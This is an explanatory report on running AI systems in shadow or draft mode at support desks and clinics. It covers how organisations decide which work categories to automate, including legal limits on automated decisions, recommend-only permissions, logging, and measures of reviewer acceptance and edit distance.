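# Shadow-mode deployment and reviewer edits: deciding which categories of work an AI system may handle alone

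## What shadow mode is and what it is used to decide

In shadow mode, an AI system runs on real work but can only make recommendations. People still do the work and remain responsible for it. The organisation records what the system recommended and what people did, and uses that record to decide which kinds of work the system may complete without review.

A support desk is a typical example. Langfuse, a company that sells monitoring tools for AI applications, describes one in its teaching example *Customer support chatbot*. A customer tries to add a colleague to a workspace and gets a "seat limit reached" message. The AI system looks up the account, finds similar old tickets and drafts a reply to tell the customer that all ten seats are in use and that they can free one or buy more. A member of staff reads the draft, edits it if necessary, and sends it.

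Commercial help-desk software now has shadow mode built in. Freshdesk's *Deploy Email AI Agent in shadow mode* explains that the system adds its draft to the ticket as a private note, which staff can use, modify or ignore. The guide suggests limiting the trial to certain mailboxes or groups of customers and monitoring the results for a period such as two weeks. When administrators are satisfied with the quality of the responses, they switch to live mode, in which the system answers customers itself. The guide gives no numerical threshold for this decision, so administrators have to work out what it shows about the system that staff sent some drafts unchanged, edited some and ignored others.

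### Two practices under one name

Freshdesk describes its shadow-mode system as running "silently in parallel with human agents", though staff can read every draft and only customers never see them. Other writers use the term more strictly. In Andrew Ng's letter *Choose the Right Point On the Automation Spectrum*, a doctor reads an X-ray and makes a diagnosis without help from the AI system, which makes its own attempt at the same time for the developers to save and analyze. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper on AI agents in small and medium-sized companies, applies the term to any run alongside the existing process that has no autonomous external effect, a definition that covers both practices.

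In *silent shadow mode*, the people doing the work do not see the system's output. In *draft mode*, a reviewer sees the output and may accept, edit or reject it. The two modes need separate names because they yield different evidence.

In silent shadow mode, the system and the human answer the same case independently. In a hospital evaluation, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, researchers hid the system's findings from radiologists and clinicians and reviewed them only afterwards, so the findings could not harm patients or influence doctors. A silent run can also expose faults that tests on stored data miss. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting obstructed kidneys in infants whose AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.50 on live cases. (AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen affected infant above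 an unaffected one, so 0.50 is no better than chance.) The researchers traced the drop to differences in the spread of ages, the balance of left and right kidneys, and the image format. After they corrected for these, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further silent datasets. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* also recommends a silent stage, because live data reflect the real mix of cases and variation in how staff capture images, while old training data may not.

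Replies to customers are harder to compare than diagnoses. A member of staff might tell the customer to deactivate a former colleague's account while the draft suggests buying another seat, and both would be right, so somebody has to read and judge the two replies. Draft mode avoids this extra work because reviewers already judge the draft as part of their ordinary work. But they do so after reading the AI's answer, and any mistake they miss can now reach a customer.

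### The stages from human-only work to full automation

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea vehicles remotely, and cites the levels of driving automation as a scale that both regulators and industry can use. Ng's five stages are enough for desk work. The table lists these stages, with draft mode replacing Ng's somewhat broader "AI assistance", and shows the evidence each can produce.

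| Stage | Who completes the case | Evidence it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Human only | Staff | Old cases with the staff's replies, for testing the system offline |
| Silent shadow mode | Staff, without seeing the output | The system's answer beside an independent human answer, on live cases |
| Draft mode | Staff, after seeing the output | An acceptance, edit or rejection for each draft, with the wording of each edit |
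| Partial automation | The system in some cases, staff in the others | Edits where staff still review; complaints, reopened tickets and later checks where they do not |
| Full automation | The system | Complaints, reopened tickets and later checks |

Draft mode provides the richest evidence about individual replies, but only while review continues. Langfuse notes that in its own example, once the bot answers customers directly, nobody edits the reply before the customer sees it, so the developers must turn to signals such as repeat contacts, some of which arrive days later. An organisation that leaves draft mode early cannot collect the missing edits afterwards unless it brings the reviewers back.

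Moving down the table also requires no change in the AI system. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that autonomy is a design decision developers can make separately from capability. The paper defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A very capable agent can have little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weaker one can run unattended on simple, well-bounded tasks. On a support desk in draft mode, staff are near the operator end of the scale because nothing goes out until they send it. When the desk automates password resets, staff become observers for that category. The model and the help articles may be unchanged, but no one now reviews the password-reset replies before customers receive them.

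### Why the decision goes category by category

A *category* is a defined kind of case or action that an organisation can automate separately from the others. Organisations decide by category because the overall rate at which staff accept drafts can differ widely from the rate in a single category. Suppose a desk produces 1,000 drafts in a week, of which 600 are for password resets, 300 for delivery questions and 100 for refund disputes. Staff send 588, 270 and 40 of these unchanged, respectively. The *unchanged-acceptance rate*, the share of drafts shown to reviewers that they used unchanged, is 89.8% overall, but 98% for password resets, 90% for delivery questions and 40% for refund disputes.

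If a manager automates everything once the overall rate passes 85%, the system will handle refund disputes alone, even though staff altered or discarded six in ten of its drafts for them. If the manager waits for 95% overall, staff will keep approving password resets, where they changed only one draft in fifty. The overall rate can also change with the mix of work, even if the drafts are no better. If password resets double the next week and nothing else changes, it rises to 92.9%.

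Acceptance rates in real deployments vary about as widely between categories. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at T-Tech that proposes both messages to customers and steps in the support software. Over one week, human operators accepted 91.7% of its proposals to transfer a chat, 86.73% of its clicks on controls and 84.81% of its proposals to close a chat, but only 50.81% of its messages. The simple mean of the four rates is about 79%, roughly 28 points above the rate for messages. Borovkov and colleagues expected the lower rate for messages because free text is more sensitive to tone, wording and policy than a click.

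Categories also differ in their stakes. *The Integrator Advantage* lists ticket routing and document classification among the tasks a company may automate, and staff dismissals and autonomous payments among those it should avoid automating. Under that scheme, no acceptance rate would be high enough to qualify payments. For the categories that remain eligible, Langfuse suggests automating those that have passed and continuing to send the rest through the support team for a while longer.

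### The inference from an unchanged draft

Langfuse also concludes in its guide that the agent is ready to face customers once drafts go out mostly unchanged across all ticket categories. The same reasoning underlies shadow mode as a whole. When a reviewer sends a draft exactly as written, the customer receives what the system would have sent alone, so the review took time but changed nothing. If this happens in nearly every case in a category, and future cases resemble past ones, the organisation can drop the review and customers will hardly notice.

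That reasoning is sound, but it compares automation only with the current reviewed process. It does not establish that the replies were right, because reviewers also change drafts or leave them alone for reasons other than correctness.

Reviewers may change good drafts. Borovkov and colleagues examined 9,370 rejected suggestions from four days of live use and had annotators read 100 samples from each broad group to find the recurring reasons. They attributed 37.2% of the rejections to operators' preferences or optional steps. An organisation that counts all such changes as errors will underrate its system and keep people on work that does not need them, which wastes money but does not harm customers.

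Reviewers may also pass bad drafts, which is the more dangerous mistake. Some of this is due to haste and some to *automation bias*, which *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) defines as the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. Automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice (errors of commission) and to overlook problems that the system did not point out (errors of omission). *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick) reports both in an experiment with an imperfect decision aid. On a support desk, a reviewer might send a draft that quotes the wrong refund deadline, which is an error of commission, or fail to notice that the draft skipped the customer's second question, which is an error of omission. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes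 from three case studies that a human in the loop cannot prevent all errors.

Two desks could each log 1,000 drafts, with 900 sent unchanged and 100 reworded for tone, even if every draft was correct at one desk and 80 of the 900 at the other quoted a wrong deadline that nobody noticed. Because the unchanged-acceptance rates and the edits would be identical, nobody could tell from the logs which desk was safe. Someone would have to recheck the drafts that reviewers had approved.

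When a reviewer misses 80 wrong deadlines in AI drafts, customers are no worse off than they would be under automation. But staff who wrote their own replies without a draft might have looked the deadlines up. A fair baseline includes that older way of working, which silent shadow mode preserves and draft mode replaces.

### How far organisations already let AI act unreviewed

Most organisations that use AI agents have kept tight limits on what the agents may do. Fortune (2025) reported on a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders by Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, sponsored by two technology vendors. In that survey, 43% trusted agents with only limited or routine operational tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised uses or noncore processes.

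The technology publication VentureBeat has since asked in monthly surveys whether organisations would let an agent put a code or system change into production, meaning the live system, based on automated tests alone. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that 75% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents allowed this or were building towards it in July 2026, and 56% in August. In August, 32% already allowed it for specific low-risk agents or changes, and 24% were working towards it within a year. The share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

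VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* gives 66% for the June wave, but this is apparently a share of all 157 respondents, including those without agents, so it does not belong in the same series. The August figure calculated over all 140 respondents is 47%.

A fall of 19 points in a month is too large to attribute to chance. July's wave had 108 respondents, according to Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026), and about 118 of August's came from organisations with agents. Between two random samples of that size, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 12 or 13 points. The larger share of final purchasing decision-makers in August, 53% against 44%, does not explain the drop either. They were the more permissive group in both months, at 88% and then 61%, so a larger share of them should have raised the total.

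But VentureBeat surveyed a separate, self-selected group of its readers and panel members in each wave, not a random sample, and a different set of volunteers can shift a result by an amount that no margin of error covers. The two figures therefore do not show that any one company changed its policy, which VentureBeat could learn only by asking the same companies twice. Plumb also notes that the data do not establish what caused the greater caution. The question was about software changes that had passed automated tests, so neither figure measures how many organisations let AI answer their customers unreviewed.

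## Choosing the categories and setting up the recommend-only run

A shadow-mode run ends in a separate decision for each category, so the organisation has to define the categories before the run begins. It also has to decide which kinds of work it will not automate whatever the results, and make sure the system can recommend actions without taking them.

### Drawing the categories

Help desks usually sort tickets by topic already, so topic is the easiest place to start. But one topic can contain different actions. In Langfuse's seat-limit example, the system might explain how to free a seat, or it might deactivate a former colleague's account. A wrong deactivation locks somebody out, which is more serious than the time a customer loses to a wrong explanation. T-Tech's operators accepted proposed chat transfers about 41 percentage points more often than proposed messages, so a combined acceptance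 rate would not have been accurate for either.

The desk can also divide work by how serious a mistake would be, which varies between customers. A reply that misstates the refund deadline may cost one customer the price of a phone case and another the price of a year's software licence. The desk can often separate such cases using facts it has when the ticket arrives, such as order value or contract type.

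*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) offers a usable checklist of faults to look for in each category: factual errors and omissions, harmful or out-of-scope advice, breaches of privacy or security, unfair treatment of some groups, changed behaviour after an update, and misuse. Out-of-scope advice matters most when setting a category's limits. Zhou's example is an assistant that should answer only questions about configuring a clinical research platform. Answering a request for a diagnosis could break the rules even if the answer is medically correct. Each category therefore needs a written boundary, and a case that fits no category goes to a person.

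How finely to divide the work is a trade-off. Suppose the support desk receives 300 delivery questions a week. Of these, 240 are requests to locate a parcel, and 1% of the drafts for them contain a material error (one that would matter to the customer or the company). The other 60 are claims for lost or damaged parcels, where the rate is 15%. The combined rate is 3.8%. If the company accepts up to 4%, the whole category passes, even though roughly one in seven claim drafts contains a material error. If it accepts only 2%, the whole category fails, and staff keep reviewing 240 parcel-tracking replies a week that the system could have handled.

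Splitting the work too finely leaves too few cases to judge many of the categories. Twenty topics, five types of action and three levels of consequence make 300 possible categories. A desk with 1,000 drafts a week would average about 27 cases per category over eight weeks, and in practice most cases would fall into a few common categories. If a category has a dozen cases and no errors, it may be safe, or the clean record may be due to chance. The number of cases needed to tell the difference depends on the error limit.

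*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) shows how finely clinicians' replies to patients can be subdivided. It sorts their contents into 8 themes and 67 finer "frames", such as the explanation of a test result or a backup plan in case a symptom gets worse. One reply can contain several frames, so a clinic could not approve frames for automation one by one. It could use them to filter replies, letting the system send one that only confirms an appointment but holding back any that also interprets a test.

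A reasonable compromise is to start with topic and action, split a category only where the consequences differ, and merge small categories only where both the action and the consequences are alike. The definitions may use only what is known when a case arrives, since the software must route live cases before their outcomes are known. "Simple refund requests" is useless as a category if staff discover which ones were simple after reading them. The desk can log finer labels in case it needs to regroup later, but it should test any new grouping on fresh cases, because anyone who searches 300 small groups for those with no errors will find some by chance.

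### What to exclude before gathering data

Some categories, most clearly those involving irreversible actions, should stay under review however well the system performs. If the system recommends deleting 500 customer workspaces and is wrong about one, its success rate is 99.8%, but a customer loses all the work in that workspace if nobody catches the error. When an organisation sets an acceptable error rate, it assumes it will find and correct mistakes afterwards. It can do that in most categories, but it can't undo a permanent deletion or the disclosure of a customer's records to a stranger.

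The organisation can sometimes redesign the action instead of excluding it. If the system can only schedule a deletion, and the customer has 30 days to cancel it, most mistakes become recoverable. The organisation can then judge "schedule a deletion" like any other category, provided customers receive and read the notice.

The other category to exclude is decisions with serious effects on a person, for legal reasons as well as prudence. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated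 decision-making*, notes that the EU's data protection authorities read the article as a prohibition, which binds the organisation even if nobody complains. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

Uber's software automatically suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently closed some whose ratings stayed low. The Dutch data protection authority ruled that these were fully automated decisions and fined the company €824,990,000, partly for failing to inform drivers properly, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, described the fine as the second-largest ever under European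 privacy law. The incidents date from 2018 to 2022, Uber has ended the practice, and its appeal is pending. Suspending a low-rated driver is a frequent, repetitive action that might score well in a shadow-mode run, but it cuts off the driver's income.

The United Kingdom now has a more permissive rule. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in UK law with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). An organisation may generally automate significant decisions if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions based even partly on sensitive data, such as health records, require either explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and either a contractual need or legal authority. A clinic that wants to automate decisions about patients'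 care based on their messages would therefore have to meet these stricter conditions.

Both regimes depend on what counts as a significant decision. In its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives examples of significant effects, including refusing online credit, freezing a bank account over suspected fraud, and setting a worker's pay. Software that only applies a simple rule set by a person, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, is not making its own decision. On a support desk, closing an account because the customer's behaviour looks fraudulent could easily qualify as a significant decision, while a password-reset reply rarely would.

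The rule still applies when an organisation automates only favourable answers, because the ICO counts either approving or refusing a public benefit or licence as a legal effect. The Act's separate law enforcement provisions cover only *adverse* effects, but its general provisions have no such limit. The ICO also advises organisations to apply the safeguards to every decision of a given type unless they can accurately identify the people significantly affected. A company that divides refund disputes by amount should therefore ask whether a small sum could still matter greatly to some customers.

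Only meaningful human review takes a decision outside these rules. Under the ICO's draft guidance, the reviewer should assess the decision while the outcome can still be affected, be able to influence it, have the authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the relevant facts. This must happen for every decision before the organisation applies it to the person. The ICO says occasional spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions unchecked. If an organisation automates a category and later checks a random sample of cases, the decisions are still solely automated in law, although the sample may reveal a great deal about the system's errors.

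The same test can apply to an organisation that is still in draft mode. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) records the regulator's earlier view that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. For a significant decision, a 99% unchanged-acceptance rate could therefore suggest that the organisation has already automated it without the safeguards. Rijo explains that in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. That case involved one company's score and another company's decision, so it does not settle the status of a draft inside a single organisation, but it makes having a nominal reviewer a weak defence.

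Details of the UK position may still change. In *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the ICO describes its guidance as a consultation draft that will inform a statutory code, and its *AdTech 3.0* report of 13 November 2026 still lists the guidance as forthcoming. The Act also lets ministers define by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement such involvement inconsistently.

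The EU's AI Act adds a separate duty for "high-risk" systems, which include many used for recruitment and credit scoring. Article 14, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This does not require a person to approve every output, so it would not by itself prevent an organisation from automating a category. The duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duty to these dates, citing delays to technical standards and to the national bodies that will supervise the rules. The postponement does not affect Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies.

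The table applies these tests to a support desk.

| Possible category | What happens if the system is wrong | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how to reset a password | The customer asks again | Eligible |
| Report where a parcel is | The customer waits or asks again | Eligible |
| Schedule a workspace for deletion, with 30 days to cancel | The customer cancels, if the notice arrives | Eligible if the notice works |
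| Delete a workspace at once | The customer loses the data | Exclude as irreversible |
| Close an account for suspected fraud | The customer may lose income or an essential service | Exclude as a significant decision |

A category excluded from automation can still be part of the run, since drafts may save staff time even if a person will always decide. The organisation should record in advance that a good result will not lead to automation. If it later wants to automate a significant decision, it needs a legal basis and the required safeguards, however high the acceptance rate.

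### Making sure the system can only recommend

Withholding permissions is safer than telling the model in the prompt not to send anything, because the model may ignore or misread the instruction. The system receives read-only access to customer records, and the functions that would send a message or issue a refund only log the attempted action. Even reading can have side effects. Opening a ticket may mark it as answered or stop a response-time clock, and some lookups notify the customer. Engineers should therefore run a few test cases and compare the state of every connected system before and after.

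GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, a guide to automated workflows on code repositories, sets out four steps. The workflow first produces only reports, then previews its proposed changes ("staged" mode), then, if necessary, makes them on a separate copy, and finally changes the live system. GitHub calls the third step "shadow evaluation". This term is narrower than "shadow mode" because the system does make changes in this step, but only to a copy that the team can discard.

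GitHub recommends staged previews when the main worry is the quality of the decisions, and a separate test copy when writing the data could itself go wrong. A support desk can use drafts to learn whether the AI system proposes the right refund. Drafts won't show whether the refund software will pay twice when two instances of the AI system pick up the same ticket, so the desk needs a test copy of the payment system to check that. GitHub advises keeping this copy small and temporary so that it never becomes a competing record of what happened.

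### What to record

GitHub advises teams to save each prediction when the workflow makes it and not to reconstruct predictions from logs later. A rerun's recommendation may differ from the one the reviewer judged. If a desk reruns last month's ticket, the customer may have changed plans, somebody may have corrected the help article, and the model may word its answer differently. Zhou adds that model providers release new versions and developers alter prompts and document collections, which can change the system's behaviour without any visible change in the product.

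| Record | Detail | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Category assigned on arrival, and the information the system received | Keeps results separate by category |
| Recommendation | Exact text or proposed action, with the time | Preserves what the reviewer judged |
| Version | Model, prompt and help articles | Shows which results belong to the current system |
| Reviewer | A consistent code for each person | Separates differences between reviewers from differences between drafts |
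| Display and time | Whether the reviewer saw and opened the draft, and time spent reading and editing | Separates a rejected draft from an unseen one |
| Final action | Exact text sent or action taken, with any reason code | Allows comparison with the draft |
| Later changes | What changed, when, and who or what changed it | Helps to find errors that the reviewer missed |

The last row needs particular care. GitHub warns that not every later edit should count as the truth, and recommends recording whether a person or software made it, whether that source is trusted, and where it came from. For example, if the help desk automatically adds a signature to every message and the log compares the draft with the message as sent, every draft looks edited and the unchanged-acceptance rate is zero. Similarly, if a rule reopens every ticket on which the customer writes "thanks" and the log doesn't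 record who or what reopened it, those tickets are counted as failed replies.

Logging only whether a reviewer opened the AI draft can overstate how often drafts are used. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* studied clinicians who could start from an AI draft or a blank page, and recorded which they chose, how much they altered the draft and how long this took. Because some clinicians might have opened the draft by accident and then deleted nearly all of it, the researchers ran a separate analysis with a minimum word-overlap score to identify such cases.

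Editing time is worth recording because an AI draft may take more time than it saves. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports researchers' conclusion that physicians may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own. To judge whether drafts save time, a desk also needs to know how long comparable replies take without one.

The record also has a legal use, since the ICO tells organisations to keep evidence of how a person took part in a decision. The regulator may soon ask for more. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that logging was among the themes of the ICO's recent call for evidence on AI agents, which will also inform the statutory code. But a complete log contains customers' or patients' private information, and Zhou lists logs kept beyond their authorised period among the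 privacy risks. The organisation should set a deletion date and restrict access before the first case arrives.

### How long to run

The run should last at least one full business cycle, the period over which the usual mix of work repeats. For many support desks this is a month, because invoices go out at the end of the month and billing disputes follow. A two-week trial, the example in Freshdesk's guide, could miss those disputes. An online shop's cycle may last a year, with a quiet autumn and many returns in January. If waiting a year is impractical, the shop can test the system on old tickets from the busy season, or automate the category only in the months it has observed and bring back review for January.

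If the desk changes the model or prompt in week three, the cases from the first two weeks come from a system it no longer uses. The desk can keep those cases for comparison, but it should base the decision on cases handled by the version it intends to automate. The simplest course is to make improvements in an early phase, then freeze the system and start counting cases.

### Silent shadow mode or draft mode

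A silent run yields independent human answers, while draft mode yields edits by people who have already read the draft.

In an example from *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, one physician kept the draft's first paragraph unchanged and rewrote the second with details about the patient. The edit shows what the draft lacked, but not whether the physician would have written anything like the first paragraph unprompted or merely found nothing in it worth deleting. Another physician was offered a 103-word draft and sent a 59-word reply. Without the draft, that physician might have written an even shorter reply, or raised a point that neither version contains.

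*Poetic or Prosaic?* reports both kinds of evidence. Thirty primary care physicians at a large academic health system received AI-drafted replies to patients' messages during a staged rollout from September 2023 to August 2024. For the baseline group of messages, the system generated drafts but did not show them, so the physicians wrote their replies unaided. For the intervention group, they used the drafts. The researchers compared drafts with final messages using several measures of similarity, and physicians also rated message quality without knowing which group a message came from.

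The system generated 66,200 drafts and presented 21,073 of them. Physicians used 2,264, or 11% of those presented. That count includes drafts they edited, so they accepted at most 11% unchanged. When physicians used a draft, the final message resembled it fairly closely. On scales from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.49 on BLEU, which measures shared short runs of words, and 0.60 on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words shared in the same order. Final messages were longer than the drafts and easier to read.

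Those similarity scores cover only the drafts that physicians chose to use, about one in nine of those offered. Physicians presumably passed over many of the worst drafts, so the scores are weak evidence of how the system would perform if it answered every message. The unaided replies in the baseline group avoid that selection, but comparing the two groups still mixes two effects, because physicians picked the better drafts and the drafts then influenced what they wrote. A cleaner approach would compare all messages for which the system showed a draft, used or not, with all messages for which it hid one.

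The study also ran long enough to show that use of the drafts declined over time, although physicians reported that the drafts saved them time and mental effort. A short trial might have captured only the early enthusiasm.

Random assignment addresses the selection problem. ZME Science's *AI could help physicians better communicate with patients* describes a 2023 trial that randomly gave some of 52 primary care physicians immediate access to AI drafts and made the others wait. Differences between the groups are therefore less likely to reflect which doctors were keen on the tool. A desk can also randomise by case, showing most drafts and hiding the rest.

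Suppose the desk receives 300 delivery questions a week and hides the AI's draft from staff for one in five. After eight weeks it has 480 replies that staff wrote unaided and 1,920 that they wrote after seeing a draft. A checker examines the 480 and an equal number of the others, without knowing which replies were unaided. At three minutes each, this takes 48 hours. If 10 of the unaided replies and 29 of the draft-based ones contain a material error, the error rates are 2% and 6%, and the drafts are making the desk's work worse even if staff accept nearly all of them. The checker can also compare the hidden drafts with what staff wrote independently.

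Randomising by case suits a small team, where one careless reviewer could distort a comparison between people. However, staff who read drafts all morning may imitate them in the afternoon, so the "unaided" replies are not wholly independent of them. Randomising by person avoids most of this problem but needs enough reviewers for their differences to average out.

The organisation should start in silent mode if the system is new or a missed error could hurt someone, and move to draft mode only when the recommendations look sound. A desk that handles low-stakes questions with a system already tested on old tickets can start in draft mode. In both cases, the organisation should hide a random share of drafts throughout the run. Otherwise it will have no current record of how well its staff do the job without them.

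## Measuring acceptance and reading the edits

The simplest figure to take from the log is the unchanged-acceptance rate, which is the number of drafts accepted unchanged divided by the number reviewers saw. Some reports divide by drafts generated or cases answered instead, which can give very different results.

### Choosing the denominator

In a hypothetical week, the system drafts replies to 1,000 tickets. Half need no answer, because the customer has only written "thanks" or has already solved the problem. Staff answer the other 500, see the draft in 400 of those cases, and send 300 of those drafts unchanged.

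| Denominator | Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 drafts generated | 30% | How much of the system's output was of any use |
| 500 tickets answered | 60% | How much of the reply work the drafts covered |
| 400 drafts seen | 75% | How often reviewers left a draft alone after seeing it |

Only the last rate reflects reviewers' judgement of the drafts, so it is the one to use when deciding about a category. The desk should still look at the 100 tickets that staff answered without seeing a draft, because if staff skip the drafts on hard tickets, the 75% rate overstates how well the system performs.

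The gap was large in one hospital study. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York City from October 2023 to August 2024 and reported 19.4% use of AI drafts. The system drafted a reply to every message, but nobody answered 80% of the messages. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, the 19.4% is the share of cases with a visible draft in which the professional chose "Start with Draft". That share almost certainly excludes the unanswered messages. If it included them, professionals would have started 97% of their replies from a draft, and the researchers would hardly have described them as hesitant. So of every 1,000 drafts, about 200 were for messages that somebody answered, and professionals used about 39 of those, or 3.9%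 of all drafts.

The numerator can also mislead, because clinicians choose "Start with Draft" before they do any editing. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) summarises one live deployment in which clinicians used 17.5% of drafts, but only 2.6% with minimal or no edits. If both figures are shares of all drafts, clinicians sent only about one in seven of the drafts they used more or less as written.

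The Dutch hospital study, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, has a similar gap. Over 16 weeks in 2024, 100 clinicians in 14 specialties sent 919 replies and started 529 of them, or 58%, from the AI draft. In 302 of those 529, less than 10% of the wording matched the draft by the researchers' measure. In the other 227, about 25% of all replies sent, at least 10% matched. Neither 58% nor 25% is comparable with an organisation's own unchanged-acceptance rate, because neither measures how often drafts were sent unchanged. Both hospital studies used systems from 2023 and 2024, so their rates are a poor guide to current models, though the counting problems are the same.

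Acceptance also doesn't reliably show how much time drafts save. In New York, the median response took 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without, but the time spent reading and discarding other drafts often cancelled the gain. In the Dutch hospital, clinicians who kept a good part of the draft took a median of 153 seconds in total, compared with 157 for those who started from a blank page, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They spent less time writing (74 seconds compared with 88) but more time reading before they started (53 compared with 34). Clinicians who started from the draft and then discarded nearly all of it took 171 seconds.

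AI drafts may save reviewers little time even when they need very little editing. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), physicians changed an estimated 8.3% of the content of 24 AI-drafted reports, yet reported no significant time saving. They still had to check every line because they remained responsible for the reports. Automation saves time mostly by removing that check.

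### Edit distance and word overlap

The log can also be used to measure how much reviewers changed the drafts they edited. *Edit distance* is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the draft into the text sent. Programs often count characters, but counting words is easier to follow. If the draft reads "Your refund will arrive within five working days" and the reviewer sends "Your refund will arrive within ten days", the distance is 2, because the reviewer replaced "five" and deleted "working". Dividing by the eight words of the longer text gives a *normalised* distance of 0.25, where 0 means the texts are identical and 1 means no word remains in its original position.

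*Word overlap* is the share of one text's words that also occur in the other, regardless of order. Here, six of the seven words in the sent version come from the draft, or 86%. The table compares this edit with two others to the same draft.

| Reviewer's edit | Normalised distance | Sent words found in the draft | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "five working days" becomes "ten days" | 0.25 | 86% | Corrects the date |
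| Inserts "not" before "arrive" | 0.11 | 89% | Reverses the promise |
| Adds "Hi Sam, thanks for getting in touch" | 0.47 | 53% | None of substance |

Both measures rank the edits in the wrong order. The inserted "not" is the smallest change but the most serious, because without it the customer would have counted on money that was not coming. The customer would have lost nothing without the greeting, which is the largest change.

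Doctors corrected facts and trimmed wording in an experiment by Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), reported in *Editing with AI*. Nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery by writing from scratch, editing an AI draft themselves, or telling the AI system how to revise its draft. One draft told patients that surgeons do not put a needle in the eye. A doctor changed the opening "No" to "Yes" and explained that some steps use needles. Far more often, doctors cut text. When they edited drafts directly, the researchers counted 39 deletions, 27 substitutions and 14 additions, and the average answer shrank from 356 characters to 264. Many of the deletions removed padding, such as a closing line telling patients to consult their doctor. In a category of work where most edits are cuts like these, a high average edit distance may mean only that the drafts are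 too long.

More elaborate measures have the same weakness. *Towards Neural Language Evaluators* (2019) points out that adding a few negations can reverse a text's meaning while its BLEU and ROUGE scores stay high. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) notes that such measures typically rate "The mat sat on a cat" as closer to "The cat sat on a mat" than "My cat sat on a rug" is. Scores that compare numerical representations of meaning cope better with paraphrase but still handle negation badly.

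Overlap scores also depend a lot on how researchers calculate them. In the Dutch study, replies that kept a good part of the draft had a median ROUGE-1 of 0.86, which the researchers interpret as clinicians using 86% of the draft. Replies written from a blank page scored 0.16, presumably because any two messages on the same subject share some words, so a score slightly above zero doesn't show that anyone used the draft. The 302 replies below the 10% threshold had a median of 0.58 on ROUGE-1 but 0.01 on BLEU-1, though both scores count shared single words. BLEU penalises texts much shorter than the one they are compared with, which may explain part of the gap. If so, the researchers may have counted some heavily shortened drafts as discarded, because their threshold relies on BLEU-1.

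The same study reports a percentage of "words adjusted", which is the difference in length between the draft and the reply. By that formula, a reviewer who replaced all 50 words of a draft with 50 others would have adjusted 0%. An organisation should therefore ask for the formula before comparing systems or vendors on any measure of editing.

Edit distance is better as a rough measure of effort. Devatine and Abraham (2024), in *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, timed four accounting experts as each corrected 200 AI answers. Character-level edit distance correlated with editing time at 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Fang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *MindCopilot*, found a correlation of 0.59 on another set of writing logs, so edit distance accounted for about a third of the variation in time. Their own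 measure, which gives more weight to corrections of fact and meaning, reached 0.69. Some of the mismatch comes from moved text, because a reviewer can move a paragraph in seconds but ordinary edit distance counts every character in it twice, once as a deletion and once as an insertion.

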